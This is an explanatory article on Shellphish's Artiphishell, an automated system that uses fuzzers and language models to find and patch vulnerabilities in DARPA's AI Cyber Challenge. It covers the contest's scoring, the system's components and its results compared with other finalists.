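# Artiphishell: Shellphish's system for finding and patching software vulnerabilities in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

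## The competition and the tasks it set

Artiphishell is a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds and repairs software vulnerabilities without human help. The hacking team Shellphish built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held from 2023 to 2025. The system works on open-source software in C and Java, and combines large language models (LLMs) with the older methods of program analysis and fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. Artiphishell came fifth of seven in the August 2025 final. Its code is public, as the rules required of every finalist.

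Giovanni Vigna, a professor at UC Santa Barbara, founded Shellphish in 2005 to compete with his graduate students in the hacking contest at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. Some of those students later became professors elsewhere, and the group behind Artiphishell came from Arizona State University, Purdue and UC Santa Barbara, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025). The team had already built an automated hacking system, Mechanical Phish, which won third place and $750,000 in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reported that Mechanical Phish carried out the most successful exploits of any system and was exploited on the fewest challenges. The team blamed its game strategy for the points it lost.

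The programs in the 2016 contest were small compiled binaries for DECREE, a simple operating system that DARPA had made for it, with seven system calls and no file storage. Many in the team thought DECREE was "the biggest thing that made the CGC possible" with the technology of the time. AIxCC's challenges came from real open-source projects, and the systems worked on the source code. The largest project, the network analyzer Wireshark, had 4.9 million lines, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of all seven finalist systems.

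The other major difference was the language models, which no team had in 2016. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in model credits for development, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Unlike in 2016, the systems did not attack one another's copies of the software, though one team's findings could still invalidate another team's patches.

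### Fuzzing and proofs of vulnerability

An invented example shows what a CRS has to do. Suppose a C program reads contact files. Each file begins with the four letters NAME, then one byte giving the length of the name, then the name itself. The program copies that many bytes into a 32-byte buffer without checking whether they fit. A file with the length 5 and the name "Alice" works. A file with the length 200 and a 200-letter name makes the program write 168 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever is stored there. An attacker who controls those bytes may be able to take over the program.

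A fuzzer can find this flaw, but the faulty function is part of a larger program, so the fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds its input into the code under test. The fuzzer starts with a seed, an input that it changes to make new ones; here the seed might be the working Alice file. A collection of seeds is called a corpus. Four random bytes spell NAME about once in 4.3 billion tries, and the program immediately rejects anything else, so a fuzzer that started from random bytes instead of a good seed could run for a long time without reaching the copying step. The fuzzer guides its search using coverage, the record of which parts of the code an input caused to run. When a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and changes it further.

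A program that writes past the end of a space in memory doesn't always crash and may carry on with damaged data. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, a check that reports errors such as out-of-bounds memory access and stops the run. With the sanitizer, the 200-letter file crashes the program every time, which makes it a proof of vulnerability (PoV). In AIxCC, a PoV submission contained the input bytes and the names of the harness and the sanitizer. The organizers then ran the input themselves to see whether the crash recurred.

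Static analysis, which examines source code for likely errors without running it, could flag the copying line immediately. But it produces only bug candidates, which are places in the code that may be vulnerable. Team Shellphish had found static analysis "not too useful" in 2016 because that contest required inputs that trigger the bug. It could help more in AIxCC, because the final gave credit for some work that needed no PoV.

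A patch can stop one crash without fully fixing the mistake that caused it. The obvious patch for the contact program rejects any length above 32. But a file that ends right after a length byte of 30 passes this check, and the program then reads 30 bytes from beyond the end of the file, because the patch doesn't compare the length with the number of bytes left.

### From the entry round to the final

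In March 2024, DARPA awarded seven small businesses $1 million each to develop their systems (DARPA, 2024). One of them was Shellphish Support Syndicate, a company that three Arizona State professors had organized to support the team. The semifinal, held at DEF CON in August 2024, cut the field from 42 teams to seven. Shellphish advanced and received another $2 million, which brought its AIxCC winnings to $3 million (ASU News, *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition*, 2024).

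Artiphishell was the only system in the semifinal to patch one of the flaws in the web server nginx, according to Purdue University's *Shellphish qualifies for AIxCC Final event with $2-million cash award* (2024). All the systems in that round together found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA's program manager, Andrew Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Even with so few patches, one that no other system produced is weak evidence that Artiphishell was ahead overall.

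The semifinal also exposed faults in the contest. A system could score for a patch only if it had first found its own PoV, which hurt systems that were good at patching vulnerabilities but weak at finding them. Each software project came with its own setup, so teams spent much of their effort getting the code to build. For the final, the organizers dropped the PoV requirement and moved to OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service, which gives every project a standard build and a set of harnesses. Three unscored practice rounds followed in spring 2025.

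The scored round opened on June 26, 2025. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) specified that teams would lose access to their own machines at that point, and the systems ran alone for about 143 hours. The systems could reach the contest's server, approved commercial LLM services and whatever they needed to build and run the challenge code. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for LLM use. A submission made after either budget ran out earned no points. The finalist Theori noted that the amount a team spent within its budget did not affect its score.

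There were 48 scored challenges, drawn from 24 projects, and they came in two forms:

- In a full scan (16 challenges) the system searched the whole codebase for flaws.
- In a delta scan (32 challenges) it received a codebase and a change to it, and only flaws that the change had introduced or exposed counted. A changed setting that switched on old, faulty code would qualify.

The organizers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. DARPA first announced 70 and later corrected the figure. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on historical flaws, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. Some challenges had no planted flaw and were included only so that systems could look for unknown ones, which also earned points.

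Not all the flaws were deeply hidden. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a blog post, calls those in the file-transfer tool curl "rather straight forward". Its author had not looked much at the other projects, and suspected that the real obstacle was the many other potential problems that bug-finding tools report in any large codebase.

### Scoring

A system could submit four kinds of work: PoVs, patches, assessments of SARIF reports, and bundles. SARIF reports are static-analysis warnings in a standard file format. The organizers issued 13, eight valid and five invalid. For the contact program, a valid report would list the copying line and the error "buffer overflow". Bundles link PoVs, patches and SARIF reports that belong to the same vulnerability.

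| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| PoV | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| SARIF assessment | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 |

The ranges for the first three come from a time multiplier, τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time). A PoV is worth 2τ points, a patch 6τ and a SARIF assessment 1τ, so a submission made at the deadline earns half of what it would have earned at the start. For SARIF assessments, time is counted from the release of the report. A bundle of a PoV and a patch adds half their combined value, plus up to 3 points for a correct link to a SARIF report. A bundle can therefore add at most 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7 points, but one wrong link makes its value negative.

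A patch earned points only if the patched program built, passed its functional tests, and survived every PoV that any team or the organizers had produced for the same vulnerability. If the organizers treated both crashes of the contact program as one flaw, the half-repair above would earn nothing once any rival submitted the truncated file. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison by another finalist, noted that teams could lower competitors' accuracy this way.

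The organizers multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. The fourth power keeps the penalty tiny until errors become common. A team loses 0.01% of its points at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, 13% at 40%, and 32% at 25%.

In a challenge that stays open for 12 hours, a system might submit a PoV after three hours, for 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points, and a working patch after six hours, for 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Bundling the two correctly adds 3.125 points, for a total of 9.375 from three accurate submissions. If the system had also submitted two patches that fixed nothing, r would be 3/5, the multiplier 0.974 and the score 9.13. With six such patches, r would fall to 1/3 and the score to 7.52. A few wrong submissions therefore lower the score only slightly, but frequent guessing lowers it substantially.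 The penalty applies only to the challenge in which the wrong submissions were made.

The rules for what counted as an error differed between PoVs and patches, which shaped how teams built their systems. Submitting a second PoV for the same flaw did not lower accuracy, but it replaced the earlier one and could be worth less because it came later. A second patch for the same flaw did lower accuracy, because only one of the two could score. A patch that failed the functional tests earned nothing but did not affect accuracy, on the reasoning that developers normally revise a patch after a failed test. Systems therefore had good reason to submit PoVs immediately and choose patches more carefully, even though patches lost value with every hour.

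### What the public knowledge rests on

AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to Artiphishell's code from both the semifinal and the final. In July 2025 two team members, under the handles clasm and honululu, discussed the system for almost an hour and a half in CTF Radiooo's *Shellphish's final AIxCC Submission with clasm and honululu* (2025). The interview was friendly, as one of the hosts, Zardus, had been on the Mechanical Phish team. After the final, Shellphish published a post-mortem, which according to Zhang and colleagues reported several faults in its own system.

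The paper by Zhang and colleagues is the fullest account. They used the submitted code of all seven systems, the organizers' database of results and logs, a questionnaire to the teams, and an internal white paper that Shellphish's Wil Gibbs shared with them. At least two security experts read each codebase. Where a team's account differed from its code, they followed the code, and they counted only functions that were switched on in the submitted version. That rule is sensible because large research systems can easily contain parts that never ran in the contest.

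The paper does not come from neutral observers, though. Its lead author, Cen Zhang, and several others belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the final, and a gift from the team helped fund the research. Other authors came from two more finalists and from Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the contest. None came from Shellphish. All seven teams received the paper's description of their techniques, but only three confirmed it. The paper does not name those three, but its acknowledgments credit co-authors from Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse with checking the description. Shellphish was therefore probably not among them, and a misreading of Artiphishell's code could have gone uncorrected.

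The scores are more reliable, since they come from the organizers' database and match the totals on Carney's slides. It is much harder to establish why a system failed at a particular task, because each team chose which of its logs to send to the organizers.

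## How Artiphishell finds vulnerabilities

Artiphishell searches for vulnerabilities in two ways at once. One part of the system runs fuzzers and supplies them with better inputs. The other uses language models to read the code, identify suspicious sections and write inputs to trigger the suspected faults. According to Zhang and colleagues, five of the seven finalists used both methods, and Artiphishell and Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, tried the widest range of fuzzing techniques.

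### The path of a challenge

If the contact program were a challenge, Artiphishell would first build it with its harness and a sanitizer. One component would look for suitable seeds for the fuzzers to start from. Meanwhile, static-analysis tools and language models would go through the source code and list bug candidates, with the copying line probably near the top. An LLM agent, a language model that calls tools in a loop and uses the results to choose its next step, would then try to write a file that overflows the buffer. If the fuzzers or the agent produced a crash, another component would compare it with earlier ones. Artiphishell would send a new crash to the organizers as a PoV and to the patching components for repair.

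Zhang and colleagues counted 53 components in the final version. Shellphish wrote its own platform to start them on demand and pass results between them. Starting them on demand makes sense because the challenges differed so much in size. The network-traffic library nDPI came with 55 harnesses, while several other projects had only one.

PatcherY, a component that writes patches, can begin only after earlier steps have produced the data it needs. According to Shellphish's documentation, *PatcherY* (2025), the command that starts PatcherY points to the inputs that caused a crash, the crash report, an index of the program's functions and a list of the functions that each code change touched.

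UC Santa Barbara announced in June 2025 that Artiphishell had "more than sixty AI agents", and the ACTION AI Institute, which Vigna directs, later repeated the figure. That is hard to reconcile with the system's 53 components, some of which are fuzzers and static-analysis tools that use no language model. The figure is possible, since a single component could contain several agents, but neither source lists the agents or explains the count, so there is no good reason to rely on it.

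### Better inputs for the fuzzers

Before the final, Shellphish collected seeds from GitHub and ClusterFuzz, the software behind OSS-Fuzz. Artiphishell picked seeds for each harness based on the harness's name and input format. A harness with "pdf" in its name, for example, would get PDF files. Matching by format helps when the name doesn't indicate what input the harness takes.

Good seeds don't exist for every format, so the system also had models write new ones. A model did this at the start, after reading the harness to work out what input it took, and again when the fuzzers couldn't get past a check. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems chose functions at the edge of the code already covered, whereas Artiphishell let the model choose which check to target. The model wrote a Python script that produced the seed. For the contact program, such a script could count the letters in a name and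 write the matching length byte.

For C programs, Artiphishell added AFL++, a widely used open-source fuzzer, to the standard one from OSS-Fuzz. Different fuzzers change inputs in different ways, so one may get past a check that stops the other. The fuzzers shared what they found. Artiphishell added no second fuzzer for Java; Team Atlanta was the only team that did.

The fuzzers for C also used dictionaries, which are lists of strings that a fuzzer can insert whole. With NAME in the dictionary, the fuzzer no longer has to produce those four bytes by chance. Artiphishell got its strings from AFL++, which can collect the constants that a program compares its input with, and from CodeQL, a tool for searching source code with queries.

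Java programs rarely corrupt memory, so their sanitizers check for misuse instead, such as an input that makes the program open a file outside its permitted folder. Shellphish loosened these checks. Zhang and colleagues don't say how, but looser checks would plausibly report near misses, which the rest of the system could then develop into inputs that trigger the original checks.

### Grammar Guy

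Random changes tend to break structured input. If a fuzzer deletes one bracket from a long database query, the program may reject the whole query before any interesting code runs. A fuzzer can avoid this by using a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid inputs. In an example from Teuchert (2019), which presents the grammar-based fuzzer Nautilus, a statement can consist of a variable, an equals sign and an expression, and an expression can be a number or the sum of two expressions. These rules produce both a=1 and a=1+2. A fuzzer with this grammar can swap one expression for another and still have a valid statement.

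A person normally has to write the grammar, but in Artiphishell, a component called Grammar Guy has a language model write it in Nautilus's notation. The fuzzer generates inputs from the first version, and the system checks which code they did not reach. The model then revises the grammar to reach more of that code.

Suppose the contact program can also read a phone number after the name, marked by the letters TEL. A first grammar might cover only names, with [5] standing for a byte of value 5:

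```
FILE   → ENTRY
ENTRY  → "NAME" [5] "Alice"
ENTRY  → "NAME" [3] "Bob"
```

The coverage record shows that the function for reading phone numbers never ran. The model looks at that function and adds rules for it:

```
FILE   → ENTRY
FILE   → ENTRY PHONE
ENTRY  → "NAME" [5] "Alice"
ENTRY  → "NAME" [3] "Bob"
PHONE  → "TEL" DIGITS
DIGITS → DIGIT
DIGITS → DIGIT DIGITS
DIGIT  → "0" | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | "6" | "7" | "8" | "9"
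```

The second rule for DIGITS refers to itself, so the grammar can now produce phone numbers of any length, including ones longer than the programmer planned for. But neither version of the grammar can produce a file that ends before the name is complete, which is what causes the second crash in the contact program. A normal fuzzer would find that crash quickly by making random changes, so a grammar works best alongside one.

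Trail of Bits, a rival team, wrote that Grammar Guy targeted formats such as SQL, URLs and binary protocols, and that it used a sizable part of Shellphish's model budget but "significantly increases their bug-finding capability". This was its "best guess" based on the podcast interview, before the code was public, and it gave no measurements. In the final, Artiphishell spent only about $2,900 of the $50,000 allowed for language models.

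### Annotations that mark progress

Coverage records which code ran but not the values the program computed, and grammars don't fix this. Suppose the contact program adds up the lengths of the names in a file and fails only when the total passes 5,000. If the fuzzer already has a file with a total of 300, a file with a total of 900 may run exactly the same code, so the fuzzer registers no progress and discards it.

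A short annotation in the source code can change this by making the fuzzer record the highest total so far and keep every input that raises it, so the search can approach 5,000 in small steps. The method comes from IJON, a 2020 fuzzing system that relied on human analysts to write the annotations. Artiphishell was the only finalist to have a language model write them. The difficult part is choosing the right value to track. If the model marks one unrelated to any flaw, the fuzzer fills its corpus with inputs that don't help it find flaws.

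### The place of angr

Shellphish is also known for angr, its open-source framework for analyzing compiled programs. In 2016, Mechanical Phish used angr to get its fuzzer past difficult checks. The framework followed an input through the program, collected the conditions that decided its path, and solved them for a new input that would take a different path. In the contact program, the first condition is that the input's first four bytes equal NAME, which a solver can satisfy immediately. Researchers call this combination of solving and fuzzing concolic fuzzing.

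The final version of Artiphishell apparently did not use angr. Zhang and colleagues list no angr component in the system and attribute concolic fuzzing to Team Atlanta alone. Their tables are organized by technique and don't describe all 53 components, so minor use of angr elsewhere is possible. The tables also cover only the final. AIxCC links to a separate release of the semifinal code, and whether that version used angr remains unsettled.

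The clearest connection is in patching, where Shellphish calls PatcherY the next generation of Patcherex, a tool from the angr project on GitHub. PatcherY, however, works on source code and uses a language model to write the patch. Its sample logs date from June and July 2024, shortly before the semifinal.

Shellphish could reasonably have left angr out of the search, because source code was available, unlike in 2016, and a language model can often read a check in the code and write an input that passes it.

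### From bug candidates to crashes

The language-model side begins with a list of bug candidates, which Artiphishell draws from several sources:

- language models that read the code
- CodeQL
- Semgrep, a tool that matches code against patterns of known mistakes
- a measure listed only as "entropy".

Entropy usually means unpredictability, so it may pick out code that looks unusual, but Zhang and colleagues don't define the term. In a delta scan, Artiphishell searches only the changed code and related code. It also treats any SARIF report from the organizers as another candidate.

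A large codebase produces far more candidates than agents can examine, so the system ranks them by a weighted vote. For example, if a warning from a model counted for three points, one from CodeQL for two and one from Semgrep for one (these weights are invented), a copying line flagged by both a model and CodeQL would get five points, and the agents would look at it before a line that only Semgrep flagged. Theori's system ranked candidates by a language model's confidence in each. Voting takes less computation because it only adds up existing results, but it may rank a subtle flaw low if only one source notices it.

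Two agents then divide the work on a candidate. The first tries to write an input that reaches the suspect code. The second tries to turn that input into one that triggers the fault. Both work through repeated attempts, and like the seed-writing models they produce Python scripts. They can consult:

- the source code and the chain of function calls leading to the suspect line
- coverage, logs and a debugger, which lets them stop the program and inspect its values
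- guidance from CWE, a public catalog of common software weaknesses.

In the contact example, the first agent is done once the coverage record shows that its file reached the line that copies the name. The second agent has to work out that nothing limits the name's length.

The division also made failed attempts useful, because if the second agent gave up, the system still had an input that reached the right place, and a fuzzer might need only a few changes to turn it into a crash. Artiphishell therefore passed the agents' results, including unsuccessful ones, to the fuzzers as seeds. The fuzzers in turn gave the agents coverage information and inputs that had reached suspect code without triggering anything. Among the other finalists, only Team Atlanta and Theori exchanged results both ways.

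A fuzzer that can trigger a flaw tends to trigger it repeatedly. The finalist Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw before crashing. Artiphishell removed duplicates with ClusterFuzz's method, which mainly compares the type of crash and the functions that were running at the time, and submitted each new PoV immediately. This kind of grouping can merge separate flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that deduplication by function could not distinguish five buffer overflows that the organizers had planted in one function of the proxy program shadowsocks, which differed only in their line numbers.

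### How much it found

Artiphishell earned 47.8 points for PoVs in the final, placing sixth among the seven teams in that category. It submitted 31 PoVs that counted, of which 28 (90.3%) were correct. The figures in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, except the numbers of correct PoVs, which are calculated from their percentages.

| Team | Points in C | Points in Java | Correct PoVs |
|---|---|---|---|
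| Team Atlanta | 52.6 | 27.0 | 43 of 43 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 49.1 | 21.1 | 41 of 45 |
| Theori | 22.7 | 31.6 | 34 of 55 |
| Trail of Bits | 31.0 | 21.3 | 28 of 31 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 22.6 | 29.7 | 28 of 35 |
| Shellphish | 31.4 | 16.5 | 28 of 31 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1 of 1 |

Shellphish came third in C but sixth in Java. The Java result is probably the fairer comparison, because the organizers released almost all the Java flaws in the first two of the contest's seven phases, when most systems were still running. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems later stopped working and lost points mainly in C.

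Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain had as many correct PoVs as Shellphish, but each earned about 4.5 more points for them. Shellphish averaged 1.7 points per correct PoV, while the other two averaged almost 1.9. Since a PoV's value depends only on when it is submitted, Artiphishell must have submitted its scoring PoVs later on average. It may have been slower to find the flaws, or later duplicates may have replaced some of its early submissions.

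To judge how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues also ran a plain parallel fuzzer, with no language model, on the same challenges. It had 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours, and they counted a flaw as found if any of three runs triggered it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, so ordinary fuzzing was enough to find more than half of them. The experiment was easier than the contest, because the researchers ran only harnesses that they knew could reach a flaw, and the fuzzer did not have to share its machines among dozens of tasks.

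The fuzzer found 30 of 40 flaws in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. Java inputs had to follow stricter rules of format and meaning, as in XML, and OSS-Fuzz supplied poorer seeds for Java. Many of the Java flaws also made the program run endlessly or use up its memory, which makes fuzzing harder. One harness for the PDF library PDFBox contained six such flaws. The fuzzer kept hitting an easy one, and the repeated delays stopped it from reaching the others.

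Artiphishell found between 7 and 16 flaws that the plain fuzzer missed. Six of the seven finalists did so, and the exception must be Lacrosse, which had only one correct PoV. Zhang and colleagues credit the systems' advantage over the fuzzer largely to language models. Of the 22 flaws that only the systems found, 15 were in delta scans, where the change to the code narrowed the models' search. Others required input with compressed data or special text encodings, which a model can produce but random changes almost never will.

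Artiphishell also missed some of the easier flaws. If at least 7 of its 28 correct PoVs were for flaws that the plain fuzzer missed, at most 21 were for the 34 flaws that the fuzzer found, so Artiphishell missed at least 13 of those. Zhang and colleagues attribute such misses across all the teams to faults in running the tools rather than to weak search methods. One flaw in systemd, for example, crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once threw away a valid PoV. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about a terabyte, enough to fill the disks of some systems.

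Nobody has measured what Grammar Guy, the annotations or any other single component contributed. Doing so would require removing components one at a time and rerunning the system, which Zhang and colleagues considered too expensive, and the contest logs are too incomplete to show which component found which flaw. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain relied mostly on plain parallel fuzzing plus language models, and each had at least as many correct PoVs as Shellphish. This is the best available evidence, and it suggests that Artiphishell's extra fuzzing techniques did not help much in the final. It is weak evidence, though, because a configuration error also held Artiphishell back.

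## How it makes, checks and selects patches

Artiphishell wrote a patch only after it had a PoV for the flaw. Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse also patched suspected flaws without a PoV. Trail of Bits counted Shellphish among the conservative teams because it required one. Shellphish gave up some possible points this way, but Artiphishell could test every patch against at least one input that had crashed the original program.

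### Tracing a crash to its cause

Root-cause analysis is the search for the code that has to change. A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program stopped, but the mistake may be elsewhere. In the contact program, the crash occurs at the line that copies the name, but the function that should have checked the length may have already finished, so the report would not list it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Firefox crashes in which only about 60% of fixes changed a function on that list.

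Artiphishell and three other finalists each used a separate LLM agent for this search before asking a model for a patch. Artiphishell's agent used static and dynamic analysis, and the system's patching components could use a debugger and warnings from Semgrep and CodeQL.

Artiphishell also compared runs statistically, with a method based on AURORA, a 2020 system for explaining crashes. A fuzzer makes many variations of the crashing input, and AURORA looks for conditions that separate the variations that still crash the program from those that don't. Suppose that contact files with name lengths of 5, 20 and 32 run normally, while files with lengths of 33, 90 and 200 crash the program. The condition "length greater than 32" is true in every crashing run and false in all the others, so the flaw is probably in the code that handles the length. The conditions can be less reliable if some variations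 trigger a different flaw. For example, if a file that ends partway through a 30-letter name also crashes the program, "length greater than 32" is no longer true in every crashing run.

Another component, which used no language model, ranked the possible causes by a weighted vote. Zhang and colleagues don't give the weights, but they say the votes came from static-analysis warnings, crash reports and invariants found by fuzzing (conditions that held across many runs).

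Kumushi, a patching system that Wang and colleagues built later, ranks functions in a similar way, and its published formula shows how such a ranking can work. One of Kumushi's authors, Yan Shoshitaishvili, is also a member of Shellphish, but the formula is not necessarily the one in Artiphishell. Take a program that uses a piece of memory after releasing it. In one of the paper's examples, a suspect function appears in three places:

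- the list of functions running at the crash (weight 0.85)
- the record of where the program released the memory (0.90)
- the record of where it reserved the memory (0.65).

The two memory records partly repeat the same evidence, so Kumushi counts the stronger one in full and only a quarter of the weaker one, and caps the result at 0.95. It then combines the memory score with the crash score as 1 − (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.85) = 0.9925. A function that appears only in memory records can't score above 0.95, so one supported by independent sources can rank above one with several clues of the same kind.

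This approach fails when no available evidence connects the crash to the fault that caused it. In one case, a fault in the compiler for the programming language mruby produced bad instructions, and the program crashed much later while running them. Kumushi added a check where the program crashed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found the compiler fault by writing a tool to display the instructions.

### The two patchers

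Artiphishell had two patchers. In the agentic patcher, a language model searched the codebase and chose what to read. The one-shot patcher used program analysis to select a small amount of relevant code, then gave it to the model in a single prompt to generate a patch.

An agent can find code that the analysis missed, but it can also search or edit the wrong places. Wang and colleagues studied 24 bugs that an earlier agent, PatchAgent, had failed to fix in ten attempts each. In nine cases it never found or examined the right place, and in another nine it examined the right line but then edited code elsewhere. A one-shot patcher can't stray from the code it is given, and it needs fewer model calls, but it will probably fail if the prompt omits the crucial function. Running both made sense because they were likely to fail on different bugs. Artiphishell also used both Claude and GPT models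 and varied their temperature, which controls how random their output is.

Zhang and colleagues list three roles in the patching system: triage, programmer and critic. They don't describe how the roles worked together, but the names suggest that the triage agent explained the crash, the programmer wrote the patch and the critic looked for weaknesses in it. When a patch failed a check, the system used the failure in its next attempt.

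PatcherY is probably the one-shot patcher. In a sample log in Shellphish's documentation, PatcherY sends a model one long prompt, receives a patch 17 seconds later and immediately tries to compile it, with no code search logged in between. The flaw was in the Linux kernel and resembled the one in the contact program. The kernel copied an encryption key without checking the key's length, which was stated in a network message. The patch added a check and released the memory set aside for the key. But the log predates the semifinal, and neither Shellphish's documentation nor Zhang and colleagues explicitly match PatcherY to one of the two patchers in the final.

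### Checking a patch

Artiphishell first built the patched program, which exposed patches that didn't compile. Building could be slow, and one version of Wireshark took more than eight minutes. Artiphishell saved the results of earlier builds so it only had to recompile what had changed.

It then ran up to 20 PoVs for the vulnerability. A bad patch for the contact program might reject only names of exactly 200 letters. That would stop the original crash, but a second PoV with a 90-letter name would still crash the program.

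Artiphishell then ran the project's own tests. A patch that stopped the program from reading names would prevent every crash, but it would fail any test that loads the Alice file. Tests don't detect changes in behavior that they don't cover. For example, a patch that rejects names of 32 letters or more would refuse a 32-letter name that fits in the buffer, but it would still pass unless a test included such a name.

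Many wrong patches pass all three of these checks. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the PoVs and crash reports for the 63 planted flaws. One was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code and writes a patch. The other was an August 2025 version of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Experts then reviewed the patches that built, stopped the PoV and passed the tests. They judged 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 patches wrong (46%) and 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%).

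Some of these patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, for example by adding a fixed limit to an endless loop. Others changed what the program did. One for the image library libavif produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and one for shadowsocks made part of the encoding code unreachable.

Artiphishell had two further checks that could catch such mistakes. In one, a language model checked whether each patch was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects. This review can catch problems that no test covers, but it may also repeat the error that led to the patch.

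Artiphishell also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes. This would probably expose the incomplete repair of the contact program, because a fuzzer can quickly produce the truncated file that still crashes it. Five minutes of fuzzing may find little in a program with a complicated input format. Fuzzing Brain was the only other finalist to do anything similar, and it fuzzed for 25 seconds and only on patches without a PoV.

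Wang and colleagues tested Kumushi and Codex on 178 bugs in C and C++ and fuzzed for 12 hours per bug. Fuzzing found new crashes in about one in eight of the patches that had passed the build, the PoV and the tests. Experts then reviewed the patches that survived fuzzing and found that 15% of Kumushi's and 22% of Codex's treated only the symptom.

One of those bugs was in the sound library libsndfile. A malformed file could contain a block size that didn't fit its number of channels, which made the decoder write past the end of a buffer. Codex's patch made the decoder stop at the end of the buffer, while Kumushi's made the program reject the file when it read the block size. Both patches passed every automatic check, but Codex's left the bad block size in place.

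### Choosing what to submit

Artiphishell kept all valid candidate patches and looked for the smallest set that fixed every known PoV. Team Atlanta's system instead stopped working on a flaw once any of its patching agents had produced a valid patch.

Suppose that Artiphishell has five PoVs and three valid patches:

| Patch | PoVs it fixes |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 |
| Q | 3 |
| R | 4, 5 |

P and R together fix all five, so Artiphishell sends those two and drops Q. It sends P first because P fixes more PoVs. If it had sent Q as soon as Q was ready, P would probably have been a second patch for the same flaw, and second patches lower accuracy.

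Artiphishell recalculated the whole set whenever a new PoV arrived. This can find a better combination, but it can also create duplicates. If a new patch S fixes PoVs 1, 2, 3 and a new PoV 6, the smallest set becomes S and R. Artiphishell then sends S even if it has already sent P. Team Atlanta's system avoided such duplicates by looking only for patches that fixed PoVs not yet covered.

To reduce duplicates, Artiphishell waited at least 60 minutes before submitting patches, which lost value in the meantime. In the earlier example of a 12-hour challenge, the total was 9.375 points. Submitting the patch an hour later lowers the total to 9.0. Submitting it on time with two duplicates gives 9.13, and with three duplicates 8.79. In this example, waiting an hour therefore raises the score only if it prevents at least three duplicates, or if a PoV found during that hour shows that the patch is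 faulty.

Artiphishell's correct patches earned an average of 4.9 points each, compared with 5.5 for Team Atlanta's. Under the time-decay formula, this means Artiphishell submitted its patches after about 35% of the available time on average, and Team Atlanta after about 16%. Artiphishell's deliberate wait must explain part of the difference, though it may also have found the flaws later. AIxCC's slides put the average time to patch in the final at 45 minutes, which is shorter than Artiphishell's minimum wait.

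### SARIF reports and bundles

Artiphishell had a language model judge whether each SARIF report was valid, without requiring a matching PoV. Of the 13 reports, 8 were valid. Artiphishell judged 9 correctly, one more than if it had called every report valid.

The approach still earned 8.5 points, second only to 42-b3yond-6ug's 9.7. Team Atlanta's system answered only when it had a PoV that seemed to match, so it could never identify a report as invalid. It gave eight answers, wrongly matched PoVs to two invalid reports, and earned 6.0 points. Artiphishell's wrong answers barely lowered its score, because its accuracy penalty for the whole final was 0.1 points, the smallest of any team.

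For its bundles, Artiphishell paired each patch with a PoV it had used to make that patch, so it didn't have to guess which submissions belonged together. All seven of its bundles were correct and earned 25.3 points in total. The other finalists used the same method and were also mostly accurate. Of the eight incorrect bundles in the final, seven failed because the patch was wrong and one because its parts didn't match.

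Artiphishell could have earned more points from bundling. It had 11 correct patches but submitted only seven bundles, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. At its average of 3.6 points per bundle, four more would have added about 14 points. None of its bundles included a SARIF report, whereas seven of Team Atlanta's linked a PoV, a patch and a SARIF report.

### How accurate the patches were

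All 11 of Artiphishell's counted patches were correct and earned 54.3 points. The numbers of correct patches below are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' percentages.

| Team | Counted patches | Correct | Patch points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 (83.8%) | 171.0 |
| Theori | 63 | 20 (31.7%) | 101.6 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 (79.2%) | 100.9 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 (23.3%) | 68.8 |
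| Shellphish | 11 | 11 (100%) | 54.3 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 (75.0%) | 14.2 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 (33.3%) | 4.9 |

Eleven patches are too few to show that Artiphishell almost never makes a wrong one. If each patch had a 76% chance of being correct, independently of the others, all 11 would still be correct 5% of the time, so 76% is the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. At Team Atlanta's rate of 83.8%, all 11 would be correct about 14% of the time.

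Zhang and colleagues attribute the perfect rate partly to strict filtering, such as the five minutes of fuzzing, and partly to the particular challenges Artiphishell patched. "Correct" also had a narrower meaning in the contest than in their review of the simpler agents, where experts looked for mistakes that PoVs and functional tests had missed. The 11 patches could contain such mistakes too.

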